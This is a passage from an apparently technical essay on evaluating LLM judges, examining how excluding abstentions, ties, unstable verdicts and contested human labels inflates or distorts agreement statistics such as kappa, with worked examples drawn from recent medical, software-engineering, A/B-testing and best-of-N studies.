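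The reanalysis also fitted a statistical model that accounts for the unreadable scans, and its estimates of sensitivity and specificity were close to those from excluding them. This agreement gives only limited support for exclusion, because how an unreadable scan would have been classified cannot be observed, and the estimates depend on what the model assumes about those scans.

The more recent *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* examined 285 vessels in candidates for a heart valve replacement, and 78 of the vessels were unreadable. Accuracy was 87% without the unreadable vessels and 66% with them. Including them also lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%, while the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%.

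The last figure indicates that the researchers counted unreadable vessels as positive, because the group of negative results didn't change. From the published percentages, one can reconstruct approximate counts. Among the 207 readable vessels, about 45 scans were positive (25 correctly) and 162 negative (154 correctly). About 8 of the 78 unreadable vessels were diseased. These counts give the following results, with sensitivity accurate only to within a few points because so few vessels were diseased:

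| Unreadable vessels | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results correct | Negative results correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 87% | 76% | 89% | 56% | 95% |
| Counted as positive | 66% | 80% | 63% | 27% | 95% |
| Counted as errors | 63% | 61% | 63% | 22% | 91% |

Counting unreadable vessels as positive lowers specificity by 26 points. It raises sensitivity slightly, because all 8 diseased vessels among the unreadable ones then count as detected, although nobody could see the disease on the scan. As with MT-Bench, the calculation doesn't show what a doctor would have concluded if forced to read those images.

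Counting unreadable vessels as positive makes sense if doctors use the scan to decide who can avoid the invasive test, because a patient with an unreadable scan still needs that test, just like a patient with a positive one. The scan is as reliable when it clears a vessel as it is when unreadable vessels are excluded, but the number of vessels needing follow-up rises from 45 to 123. An LLM judge that clears some answers and sends the rest to a person can be assessed the same way, by how often it is right when it clears an answer and how many cases the person has to review.

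## Which cases are dropped and what papers report about them

Excluding undecided cases inflates agreement if the judge and the human would have agreed less often on those cases than on the others. The usual explanation is that raters abstain more on hard cases and also agree less on them. Three studies from 2026 recorded which cases raters left undecided or disputed, and each tests part of this explanation on real labels.

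### Physicians abstain more on hard questions, most judges do not

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQADE, a set of 3,800 German exam-style medical questions with five model-written answers each. Ten physicians labelled the 19,000 answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. They also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. All ten labelled the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Two labelled the answers to each of the other 3,600, and another joined if the first two had not settled every answer. Nine LLM judges then labelled all 19,000 answers with the same three options.

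The table shows how often the physicians and four of the judges abstained, with questions grouped by their average difficulty rating:

| Difficulty | Questions | Physicians (median) | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1,802 | 2.68% | 0% | 0.08% | 4.86% | 5.26% |
| Second | 1,266 | 4.73% | 0% | 0.08% | 3.71% | 7.65% |
| Third | 572 | 5.97% | 0% | 0.21% | 3.57% | 6.99% |
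| Hardest | 160 | 13.74% | 0% | 1.38% | 3.62% | 7.50% |

The median physician abstained five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. On the hardest questions, a quarter of the physicians abstained on more than 41% of answers, while another quarter abstained on less than 8%.

Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, which agreed best with the physicians, never abstained. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B abstained most and agreed with the physicians least, and Qwen3-4B abstained slightly more often on easy questions than on hard ones. Excluding the judges' abstentions would therefore do little to remove hard questions from this data set. The prompt may partly explain why the judges abstained so rarely, because it described them as medical experts and allowed abstention only for lack of expertise.

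Answers without a physician consensus were also more common among hard questions. Depending on which model wrote the answers, 1.1% to 1.7% of them had no consensus in the easiest group of questions and 1.9% to 8.8% in the hardest.

The same physicians also rated the difficulty, which weakens this evidence. A physician who doesn't know a field has a reason both to abstain and to call the question hard, so some of the association comes from gaps in the physicians' knowledge. The physicians also agreed poorly on difficulty, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters) of 0.208. Still, the ratings seem to capture some real difficulty, because the answering models did worse on questions rated harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.9% of the easiest questions correctly and 47.3% of the hardest.

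MedQADE supports the first part of the explanation, that people abstain more on hard cases. It doesn't show whether the second part is true, because Philipp and colleagues report agreement between judges and physicians for the core as a whole, not by difficulty.

Abstentions this rare can't change average agreement much, even if agreement falls steeply with difficulty. Suppose agreement is 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% in the four groups, from easiest to hardest. If every physician abstained at the median rates, the hardest group's share of the ratings would fall from 4.0% to 3.6%, and average agreement would rise from 82.1% to 82.3%. The real effect could be larger, since physicians probably abstain on the hardest questions within each group.

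### What the comparison with physicians leaves out

On the 200-question core, Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physician consensus. Philipp and colleagues also held out each physician in turn and measured agreement with the consensus of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709, so Gemini came close to a typical physician. Pairs of physicians agreed less, with an average kappa of 0.612. Comparing Gemini with that lower figure would have unfairly made it seem better than a physician, because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label.

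All these figures exclude abstentions pairwise, meaning each comparison drops only the answers on which either side gave no verdict. The consensus is the majority verdict among the physicians who gave one. If six physicians abstain and four say "correct", the answer counts as correct, just as it would if all ten had said so.

As a result, kappa doesn't measure how judges behave where physicians abstained. Gemini 3 Flash gave a decisive label on every such answer, so its overcommitment rate relative to any single physician is 100%. This isn't necessarily a fault, because physicians abstained when they lacked expertise, and a colleague from another specialty may have known the answer. Checking whether the judge was also right would require comparing it with the consensus separately for answers with few abstentions and answers with many. Philipp and colleagues plan to release the individual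 ratings, which would make this comparison possible.

The exclusion probably flatters the physicians more than the judge. Gemini had to label every answer, while each physician could skip the ones outside their expertise. Physicians agreed with the consensus of their colleagues on 88.3% of the answers they labelled, and Gemini agreed with the consensus on 87.8%. Suppose a physician abstains on 5% of answers and would have agreed with the consensus on half of those if forced to choose:

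0.95 × 88.3% + 0.05 × 50% = 86.4%

The physician would then score lower than Gemini, as would any physician whose forced verdicts on the skipped answers matched the consensus less than 78% of the time. The gap is small either way, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's agreement is 84.9% to 90.3%.

The only answers left out of the comparison entirely are those on which the physicians reached no consensus, and there are too few of them to change Gemini's result much. They make up 2.0% of the full set and 21 of the 1,000 answers in the core. Gemini's agreement would have been 86.0% if it had been wrong on all 21 and 88.1% if it had been right on all of them. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.60, and if that stayed the same, kappa would lie between roughly 0.65 and 0.70.

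Reaching that 2.0% took extra labeling. In the larger part of the data set, the first two physicians reached no majority on 2,770 of 18,000 answers (15%). An additional physician settled 2,537 of these but created 120 new ties. A third vote can create a tie only if one of the first two physicians abstained, so the earlier "consensus" on those 120 answers came from a single physician. With a smaller budget, the same study might have excluded seven times as many cases.

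### Unstable verdicts hide low agreement

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, excluded a much larger share. They asked 21 LLM judges to compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, humor and factual accuracy. Each judge picked the response with more of the attribute, once in each answer order. A judgment counted only if the judge picked the same response both times, and two judges' agreement on an attribute covers only the comparisons where both judges did so.

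The study's main finding is that judges often agree on attributes even when they disagree about which response is better overall. On the 11,524 pairs where at least a third of the judges with a definite overall verdict sided with the minority, judges agreed on 49.8% of overall verdicts but 84.3% of attribute judgments. Joint coverage for the attributes was only 18.7% on these pairs, compared with 26.1% on the rest. Depending on how the missing comparisons would have turned out, agreement across all attribute comparisons on these pairs could be anywhere from 16% to 97%.

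The stability rule leaves more evidence than an ordinary abstention does. When a verdict flips, the judge's first answer is still on record, so it is possible to estimate how often judges agreed on the comparisons that the rule removed. The estimates below use 19 of the judges, because Cao and colleagues set aside two small models that chose the second position about 80% of the time. They subtract the stable comparisons from all those where both judges gave a first answer:

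| Overall verdicts of the two judges | Coverage, first answers | Agreement, first answers | Coverage, stable only | Agreement, stable only | Agreement on removed comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 52.9% | 78.5% | 30.4% | 91.9% | about 60% |
| Different winners | 48.0% | 69.5% | 22.0% | 85.9% | about 56% |

For pairs with different winners, for example, the calculation is:

(0.480 × 0.695 − 0.220 × 0.859) / (0.480 − 0.220) = 0.56

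(The results are approximate because the published figures are averages over 171 pairs of judges.)

Random answers would agree half the time, so the judges agreed only slightly more than chance on the removed comparisons. This is direct evidence that the exclusion removed cases with low agreement, although the agreement is between LLM judges, not between a judge and a person.

Coverage also fell along with agreement. Cao and colleagues used reference labels as a rough guide to difficulty. Joint coverage on the attributes was 32.2% when both judges' overall verdicts matched the reference and 26.6% when both went against it. Agreement on first answers was 79.3% in the first case and 76.2% in the second.

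The main finding, that judges agree more on attributes than on overall verdicts, depends on excluding unstable judgments. On the same response pairs, judges agreed on 90.7% of stable attribute judgments and 77.1% of overall verdicts. With first answers only, the figures were 76.5% and 76.7%. When Cao and colleagues kept "no stable judgment" as a third label, average kappa was lower for attributes (0.425) than for overall verdicts (0.491). They report these checks in an appendix and conclude that the finding applies only to attribute judgments that both judges make reliably.

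The stability rule is still reasonable, since many of the missing comparisons may have no right answer. For example, often neither response contains any humor. But similar agreement figures can come from very different amounts of data. Judges agreed on 96.5% of stable judgments about verbosity and 92.8% of those about self-correction, but joint coverage was 55.8% for verbosity and only 2.1% for self-correction.

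### Cases on which people disagree

Many validations drop cases because the human raters disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measures how judges perform on such cases in three software engineering data sets, where several people had rated code summaries, commit messages (short notes explaining a code change) and code readability. Nobody abstained, but a validation requiring a clear human majority would drop the contested items.

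The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the median human rating and the judge that did best in the original study. High consensus means that all raters gave the same score, except for readability, where it means that at least five of nine gave the median score.

| Criterion | Share with high consensus | All items | High consensus only | Most contested only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 51% | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
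| Java summaries: conciseness | 64% | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 48% | 0.22 | 0.44 | −0.54 |
| Python summaries: content | 32% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 43% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 30% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 8.5% | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Commit messages: why | 21% | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
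| Code readability | 48% | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Agreement on the most contested items was lower than overall agreement for all nine criteria, although some criteria had very few such items (nine code snippets for readability). Keeping only high-consensus items raised agreement for six criteria, left one unchanged and lowered two. The largest increase, from 0.41 to 0.87, came from keeping 34 of 400 commit messages.

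The drop from 0.75 to 0.58 shows that exclusion can make a judge look worse. He and colleagues attribute low values on these messages to skewed scores, which raise chance agreement. The drop was larger for the frontier models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which had alphas of 0.60 to 0.64 on all messages but only −0.03 to 0.30 on the unanimous ones.

Low agreement on contested items doesn't necessarily mean the judge is wrong. If three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5, the median is 3, but a judge that answers 4 has hardly made a mistake. Knowing how well a person would do on the same items is therefore useful.

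The most contested ratings of summary content were grouped together because the raters disagreed on them, which guarantees a low human benchmark. GPT-4-turbo therefore seemed to beat people easily, with an alpha of 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python against a human benchmark close to zero.

He and colleagues tested for this effect by treating one of the three human raters as the judge and calling a summary contested if the other two disagreed. The held-out rater beat the benchmark by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30. Selecting items on which two raters disagree can therefore make any other rater look better than those two, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence that it judges difficult summaries better than people do.

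Dropping contested items makes judges look worse in comparison with people. Among items that all raters scored identically, human agreement is perfect by construction, and every judge falls short. In another check, He and colleagues selected the unanimous commit messages without using the held-out person's rating. Human agreement on them was 0.93 for "what changed" and 0.76 for "why" instead of 1. GPT-4 was still significantly worse, but the selection had caused a good part of its apparent shortfall on "why". A validation that keeps only clear human labels needs a human benchmark from people whose ratings were not used to choose the cases.

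He et al. also propose a score that gives contested items less weight without using a fixed cutoff. An item's weight is the average distance between a random rating and the human ratings, minus the average distance between the human ratings, or zero if the result is negative. On a five-point scale where all scores are equally common, three ratings of 5 give a weight of 2.0 − 0 = 2.0. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give 1.73 − 2.67, which is negative, so the weight is zero. The score still excludes 4% to 34% of items, depending on the criterion, but others can reproduce the rule.

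### What papers report

Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers about LLM judges and related evaluation systems. For each paper, they recorded the kind of output, the metrics and the relevance to their analysis. Eleven papers mainly concern graded scores, seven pairwise comparisons and three binary labels. The other three cover panels of judges or a mixture of tasks.

They found that some papers exclude ties, refusals, unreadable outputs and "insufficient information", while others merge them with a valid label. Papers almost never present this treatment as a deliberate choice. Zheng and colleagues are an exception, because they report agreement with and without ties. RAGAS, a 2023 system for checking answers against retrieved documents, is more typical, because its prompts mention insufficient information but the paper doesn't report this outcome separately.

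The audit doesn't count how many papers exclude undecided cases, so it can't show how common the practice is. Rao and Callison-Burch say it isn't a comprehensive survey. It is also dated, with 14 papers from 2023, seven from 2024 and three from 2025.

Their checklist for reporting agreement has eleven items, and three of them directly concern undecided cases:

- State with every number how the analysis treats abstentions, ties and invalid outputs.
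- Report the rates of these outcomes as results in their own right. A change in the abstention rate is often the first sign that a prompt has become unstable or the data have changed.
- If the analysis excludes undecided cases, report coverage next to performance and, where possible, check whether abstention depends on difficulty, criterion, prompt or judge.

Another checklist item covers rubric criteria for which the human or the judge always gives the same label. Some agreement statistics are undefined for such criteria. Under the checklist, researchers should list these criteria with their counts instead of silently dropping them.

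More recent papers follow this advice to varying degrees. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) checked GPT-5's scores against manual labels on 40 answers and reported a weighted kappa of 0.702. It states that its agreement statistics exclude rows marked "uncertain", each of which is 2.5% of the sample. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, reports 96.3% agreement between two judges on 20,548 "jointly valid" evaluations. The phrase makes the exclusion clear, but readers also need the total number of evaluations to calculate joint coverage.

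*Ontology for Policing* (Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based system, not an LLM judge, against the majority answer of six reviewers on five police reports. For each question, a table lists the system's agreement with the reviewers on reports where they had a clear majority, and the share of reports where they had none. Agreement was 100% on how the incident began, but the reviewers had a clear majority on only three of the five reports. Agreement was also 100% on the participants' roles, but on only two reports. No report had a clear majority on the point of entry, so the table correctly leaves agreement blank. The abstract gives the 100% for how incidents began but omits its coverage of three out of five reports.

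### Large validations with macro F1

Some validations avoid undecided cases by requiring a decisive label from everyone. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, required annotators to mark each of 450 answers as correct or incorrect. The judge agreed with them on 93.1%, with a kappa of 0.862 and a macro F1 of 0.931. The scores cover every case, but the labels don't show which answers the annotators were unsure about. The researchers chose 225 answers that the judge had called correct and 225 that it had called incorrect, so macro F1 and kappa could be lower on a less balanced set.

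OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health conversations, has a much larger set of human labels for testing its grader. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes tools for building medical language models, used the same set to test another judge. The set has 29,511 judgments of whether a response meets a criterion, each labeled by two to five physicians. The only labels are "met" and "not met". If physicians were unsure, their answers were either recorded as one of these labels or removed before scoring.

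HealthBench keeps the cases on which physicians disagree. It calculates macro F1 by comparing the judge with each physician's label separately instead of with a majority vote. When two physicians disagree, any verdict matches one and contradicts the other, so even an ideal judge can't get a perfect score. Suppose two physicians label every case and disagree on 20% of them, and a judge matches the physicians on 75% of the cases where they agree. Its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.70. Dropping the disputed cases would raise that to 0.75.

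In *MeditronFO*, the judge Gemma-4-31B reached a macro F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians scored against their colleagues. As on MT-Bench, a judge can score higher than the humans by consistently giving the most common verdict, so the result doesn't show that Gemma-4-31B judges better than a physician.

This validation also covers only HealthBench's "consensus" criteria, while the full benchmark includes others. When Gemma-4-31B graded the model gpt-oss-120b, the scores were 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's published ones on the consensus criteria, but 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hardest part. These differences don't show which grader is right, but they do show that the gap between the two can change direction on criteria the validation leaves out.

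## Experiments that force or withhold a verdict

Some experiments obtain the missing verdicts instead of estimating or bounding the effect of excluding undecided cases. One way is to make the judge vote on every case and withhold the weak verdicts afterwards. Another is to return to the tied cases and ask for a verdict in a different format.

### Predicting the winners of A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and measures which version leads to more purchases or sign-ups. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) examines whether an LLM judge can predict the winner from screenshots. The study comes from Squoosh, which sells such predictions, and it discloses this conflict of interest. The correct answer is the test's outcome rather than a human opinion, so the scoring doesn't have to account for human abstentions.

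The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, voted 16 to 20 times on each of 330 tests and saw the screenshots in both orders. The vote margin is the difference between the votes for the two versions, divided by all votes. A threshold of 0.6 accepts a majority of at least 13 to 3 in a panel of 16, or 16 to 4 in a panel of 20. Every vote is on record, so Dooskin could score the same judge at several thresholds (95% intervals in brackets):

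| Minimum margin | Judge coverage | Kappa, all labels | Kappa, significant labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.141 (0.034 to 0.245) | 0.108 (−0.049 to 0.264) |
| 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 (0.112 to 0.470) | 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555) |
| 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 (0.080 to 0.504) | 0.267 (−0.045 to 0.556) |
| 1.0 (unanimous) | 25% | 0.268 (0.011 to 0.515) | 0.165 (−0.151 to 0.492) |

Withholding the verdicts with the narrowest margins doubles kappa, from 0.141 to 0.294. If both halves of the tests have the same label frequencies, the overall kappa is the weighted average of the two halves, which gives the kappa of the withheld verdicts:

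(0.141 − 0.49 × 0.294) / 0.51 = −0.01

The judge therefore seems to have done no better than chance on the tests that the threshold removes. The true figure may differ somewhat, because the two halves probably have different label frequencies. But a reader who saw only the 0.294 would think the judge had some skill at predicting A/B tests in general, when its skill seems confined to the half that the threshold keeps.

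Stricter thresholds bring no further improvement. The three estimates with a threshold are too close, given their intervals, to tell which threshold is best. On significant labels, kappa falls as the threshold rises from 0.6 to unanimity, although these intervals are wide too.

The table includes the last column because many of the recorded winners may not be real. The tests come from the case library of an agency that redesigns web pages. Dooskin reviewed 336 of the library's labels, recalculating the statistics where figures were published, and found that 148 (44%) came from tests with no significant difference between the versions. Another 36 had no published figures to check. The remaining 152 labels are the most trustworthy, and on these the judge's kappa without a threshold is compatible with no skill.

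Dooskin also argues that the judge agrees more with the unreliable labels than with the reliable ones, because the agency and the model share the same folk wisdom about which designs should win. This explanation is plausible, but the kappas of 0.141 and 0.108 are too close to establish it. The original version won 30% of the non-significant tests and 20% of the significant ones, and kappa tends to be lower when one label dominates. (Dooskin's appendix wrongly describes kappa as invariant to the base rate.) At a threshold of 0.6, kappa is instead slightly higher on the significant labels.

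Comparing judges with each other gives better evidence for a shared prior. On 159 tests, Gemini 3 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.736 with each other, but only 0.214 and 0.178, respectively, with the actual winners. Both panels were unanimous in 34 cases, and they picked the same version in all of them.

Votes within a panel also overlap heavily. If ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same test, a panel of 16 contains as much information as this many independent votes:

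16 / (1 + 15 × ρ)

Dooskin measured correlations of 0.34 to 0.51, at which 16 votes give about as much information as two independent votes, so a unanimous panel may reflect a single opinion.

People do no better at this task. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the winners of 50 significant tests, of which each version had won half. Their kappa with the outcomes was −0.03, and −0.01 on the predictions they were most confident about. They agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.53). Dooskin concludes that the judge with a threshold is at or above the human ceiling. But the two results come from different sets of tests, and the judge's lower bound of 0.025 on significant labels is close to chance.

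### Confident verdicts on held-out tests

Dooskin tried four thresholds on the same data, so the best result could be partly luck. To check, the company preregistered a plan and ran the judge on 109 tests that it had not used for calibration. The plan was to accept only unanimous verdicts, which had covered 27.8% of the calibration tests with a kappa of 0.349.

Coverage held up, at 33 of 109 tests (30.3%), but kappa did not. The reported figures are enough to reconstruct the table of labels, with A for the original page and B for the new variant:

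| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A won | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B won | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| Total | 6 | 27 | 33 |

The judge was right on 25 of 33 tests, an accuracy of 75.8%. That sounds respectable, but always choosing the variant would have been right on 31 of 33, or 93.9%. Kappa exposes the problem because chance agreement is so high:

chance agreement = (2 × 6 + 31 × 27) / 33² = 0.780

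kappa = (0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780) = −0.100

The judge was right slightly less often than would be expected if it had chosen each version the same number of times but at random. It chose A six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that A had won. Its macro F1 was also lower than the fixed rule's, at 0.43 compared with 0.48.

Restricting the score to unanimous verdicts made the labels more lopsided. The variant won 76% of decisive tests in the whole library but 94% of those on which the panel was unanimous. As in the earlier example where exclusion lowered kappa, few cases of the rarer label remained, so the result depends heavily on each of them. Kappa would have been 0.14 if the judge had recognised one of the two A winners, and 0.34 if it had recognised both, almost the same as on the calibration data.

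The small number of verdicts is the main reason the result is inconclusive. Even if the judge's true kappa were 0.30, Dooskin estimates that a test with 33 verdicts would have only a 36% to 59% chance of detecting it. The plan therefore required about 140 unanimous verdicts to confirm the skill, and treated a negative result from a smaller sample as inconclusive. At 30% coverage, 140 verdicts would take about 460 tests. The company's planned follow-up has roughly 300, which would yield about 90 unanimous verdicts.

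The reported 95% interval for the held-out kappa runs from −0.200 to 0.000, but its upper limit of zero is a consequence of the small sample and shouldn't count as evidence that the judge lacks skill. The interval comes from resampling the same 33 verdicts, none of which correctly picks A. With two labels, kappa can be positive only if some verdicts are correct on each label, so no resample could produce a positive value.

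The test has two other limitations. An earlier version of the system had already scored about 103 of the 109 tests, so they were not entirely new to the developers. Also, the plan was to test unanimity, but the most favourable result on significant labels came from a margin of 0.6, and that result has not yet had its own held-out test.

The verdicts were very stable, but stability doesn't show that a verdict is right. On the 31 tests where an earlier run had also produced a unanimous verdict, the two runs agreed every time. An analyst who discards unstable verdicts would have kept all 31, even though the judge showed no skill on the held-out set.

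### Applying the threshold inside the bootstrap

The intervals above come from the bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating the study. The analyst draws 330 tests at random from the original 330, with replacement, so some tests appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then calculates kappa on the new sample and repeats the process, in this study 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

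When a judge may abstain, Dooskin resamples all the tests, applies the threshold to each new sample and calculates kappa on the tests that pass. Applying the threshold once and resampling only the tests that passed would fix the number of verdicts at 33, but a different set of 109 tests could have produced more or fewer. Most resamples of the held-out set would contain between about 24 and 42 verdicts. Ignoring this variation makes the interval for kappa too narrow and leaves no way to calculate an interval for coverage, which here would run from roughly 22% to 39%.

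With a threshold fixed in advance, the effect on kappa is small. For the held-out test, the shortcut would understate the width of the interval by only about 1%. The error can be much larger when the threshold depends on the data. If an analyst tries four thresholds and reports the one with the highest kappa, they need to repeat the search in each bootstrap sample, because the best threshold might differ between samples. The intervals in the first table omit this step and describe the uncertainty at each threshold separately, so the interval for the threshold that happened to do best is too optimistic.

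Repeating the search also isn't enough if the analyst picks the threshold and calculates kappa on the same resampled tests, because kappa will still tend to be too high. Scoring the chosen threshold on tests left out of the bootstrap sample, or on a separate held-out set, avoids this.

Analysts who validate a judge against people can do the same by resampling all cases, including those that either rater left undecided, and only then excluding the undecided ones. To compare two judges, they can use the same resampled cases for both, even if the judges abstained on different ones. This method would also give an interval for the gain from withholding verdicts, which was 0.153 (0.294 − 0.141) in the A/B-test study.

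A narrow interval may also reflect only one source of uncertainty. To see whether smaller panels would suffice, Dooskin repeatedly drew nine of the recorded votes for each test. At a margin of 0.6, kappa on significant labels was 0.271, with a range of 0.165 to 0.363. The full panel's kappa was 0.311, with a wider interval of 0.025 to 0.555. The nine-vote range is narrower because it covers only the variation from drawing different votes, with the tests held fixed, and the tests are the larger source of uncertainty.

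### Ties that disappear in a direct comparison

In the A/B-test study, the withheld verdicts contained almost no information. Ties can lose much more information when they result from the format of the judge's output. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and a judge picks the one to use. The judge, GPT-5, gave each answer a separate score from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores.

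To find out whether the judge really couldn't tell these answers apart, Landesberg took 7,000 pairs and asked the same judge to compare the two answers directly. The prompt still allowed a tie, but only if the answers were truly indistinguishable. The two formats gave very different results:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy when the judge had a preference | 75.2% | 81.1% |
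| Accuracy with each tie counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Recovery is the quality gained by following the judge instead of choosing at random, divided by the gain from always choosing the better answer. A metric computed only on the pairs the judge decides would show a difference of about 6 percentage points between the formats. It would leave out most of the improvement, which comes from the judge deciding many more pairs.

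In 3,662 pairs, the judge's separate scores were tied, but one answer was better according to the reference. When the judge compared the answers directly, it reached a decision on 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of those decisions were correct. Accuracy rose with the gap between the reference scores, from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest. So the judge could often tell the answers apart even when it had scored them equally.

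The tied pairs were also not much harder than the others. The published figures imply that the direct comparison was right on about 84% to 85% of the pairs that the separate scores had decided. Those pairs include most or all of 500 easy ones in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. Without them, the figure would be roughly 82%, compared with 78.5% on the ties.

The accuracy of a forced verdict depends on how the analyst forces it. When a judge has given two answers the same score, breaking the tie with a coin flip would be right half the time. On the same kind of pair, asking the judge to compare the answers directly produced the right verdict nearly four times in five. Analysts who estimate how a judge would do without abstaining should state which method they assume, and it should match the one the final system will use.

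Breaking ties doesn't always recover a preference. In a smaller experiment on 500 prompts, Landesberg scored each answer five times and averaged the scores. This reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Adjusting the scores by answer length also broke ties and slightly improved recovery on average across five judges. But it lowered the accuracy of the judges' preferences by 3.7 percentage points, because longer answers weren't reliably better or worse.

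Ties were also a poor guide to which prompts to send to a better judge. Choosing the prompts with the smallest score differences gained almost nothing over choosing at random, because nearly every prompt had a tie for first place and the score differences could hardly separate one prompt from another. When the judge also had to give a 95% interval for each score, the width of the interval was more useful. With 25% of prompts sent to the better judge, choosing those with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible gain, compared with 5% for score differences.

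The advantage of direct comparison may not carry over to larger sets of answers. In two small tests with four answers per prompt, Landesberg had the judge compare every pair. Recovery was lower than with separate scores, at 12.3% versus 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) and 68.6% versus 79.8% for GPT-5 (40 prompts). The pairwise comparisons also used about twice as many tokens or more.

The origin of the reference scores is a more serious concern. Landesberg takes them from an earlier data set without saying who or what produced them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used almost the same number of prompts from the same source, also compared answers from five systems, and took their reference scores from GPT-5. If the later study used the same scores, its "correct" verdicts are those that match GPT-5, not necessarily those that people would prefer. The 78.5%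 would then partly measure how consistent one model is across two formats.

Some results fit this explanation. In a comparison of five judges, GPT-5.2's scores correlated with the reference at 0.87, while the other four judges' correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.59. But the main judge, which the paper identifies as the same version of GPT-5, reached only 0.47, which is surprisingly low for a model compared with itself. The experiment still shows that changing the format can turn most ties into informative verdicts, though how often those verdicts would match human preferences remains uncertain.

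### When more than one label is reasonable

Treating forced verdicts as the truth assumes that each case has one right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is often false. Whether a comment is toxic may depend on the cultural context, for example, and a rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable. If the rater has to choose one, the label partly reflects how that rater tends to resolve such doubts. Whether two raters give the same label is therefore not a reliable sign of whether they view the comment the same way.

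The paper's alternative is to let raters mark every label they consider reasonable. The marked labels form a "response set". A question with two labels has three possible sets: the first label, the second label or both. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gives a mathematical account of what is lost when raters must choose a single label.

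Suppose 100 people and an LLM judge sampled 100 times rate the same comment. Among the people, 40 consider only "toxic" reasonable, 20 only "not toxic", and 40 both. If half of this last group choose "toxic" when they must pick one label, the forced labels divide 60 to 40. The judge's answers divide the same way, but each time it considers only the label it chose to be reasonable:

| | Forced label: toxic | Forced label: not toxic | Marks "toxic" as reasonable | Marks "not toxic" as reasonable |
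|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The judge's forced labels match people's perfectly. In the response sets, 80% of people would accept the label "toxic", compared with 60% of the judge's answers. If a platform removes comments that at least 70% of raters could reasonably call toxic, it would remove this comment based on people's ratings but keep it based on the judge's.

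Guerdan and colleagues measure the disagreement with the squared differences between the shares that marked each label, added up over the labels and averaged over all cases. For this comment:

(0.80 − 0.60)² + (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.08

A value of zero means people and the judge accept each label equally often. The shares can add up to more than 100% because a rater may accept several labels.

The forced labels alone can't reveal the response sets. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many distributions of response sets can produce the same forced labels when the available labels don't cover every possible set. More raters don't solve this problem. An analyst needs to know how raters choose when several labels seem reasonable, which the paper expresses as a probability β:

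β = share of raters choosing the negative label who would also accept the positive one

In the example, 40 people choose "not toxic", and 20 of them would also accept "toxic", so β is 0.5 for people, while it is zero for the judge. Comparisons based on forced labels are misleading when β differs between people and judges, or among judges.

The researchers gave eight commercial models both kinds of question on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, and sampled each model ten times per case. The estimated β varied by model, ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of news summaries. These models are now old, but the calculation applies to any judge.

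### How the choice of labels changes the ranking of judges

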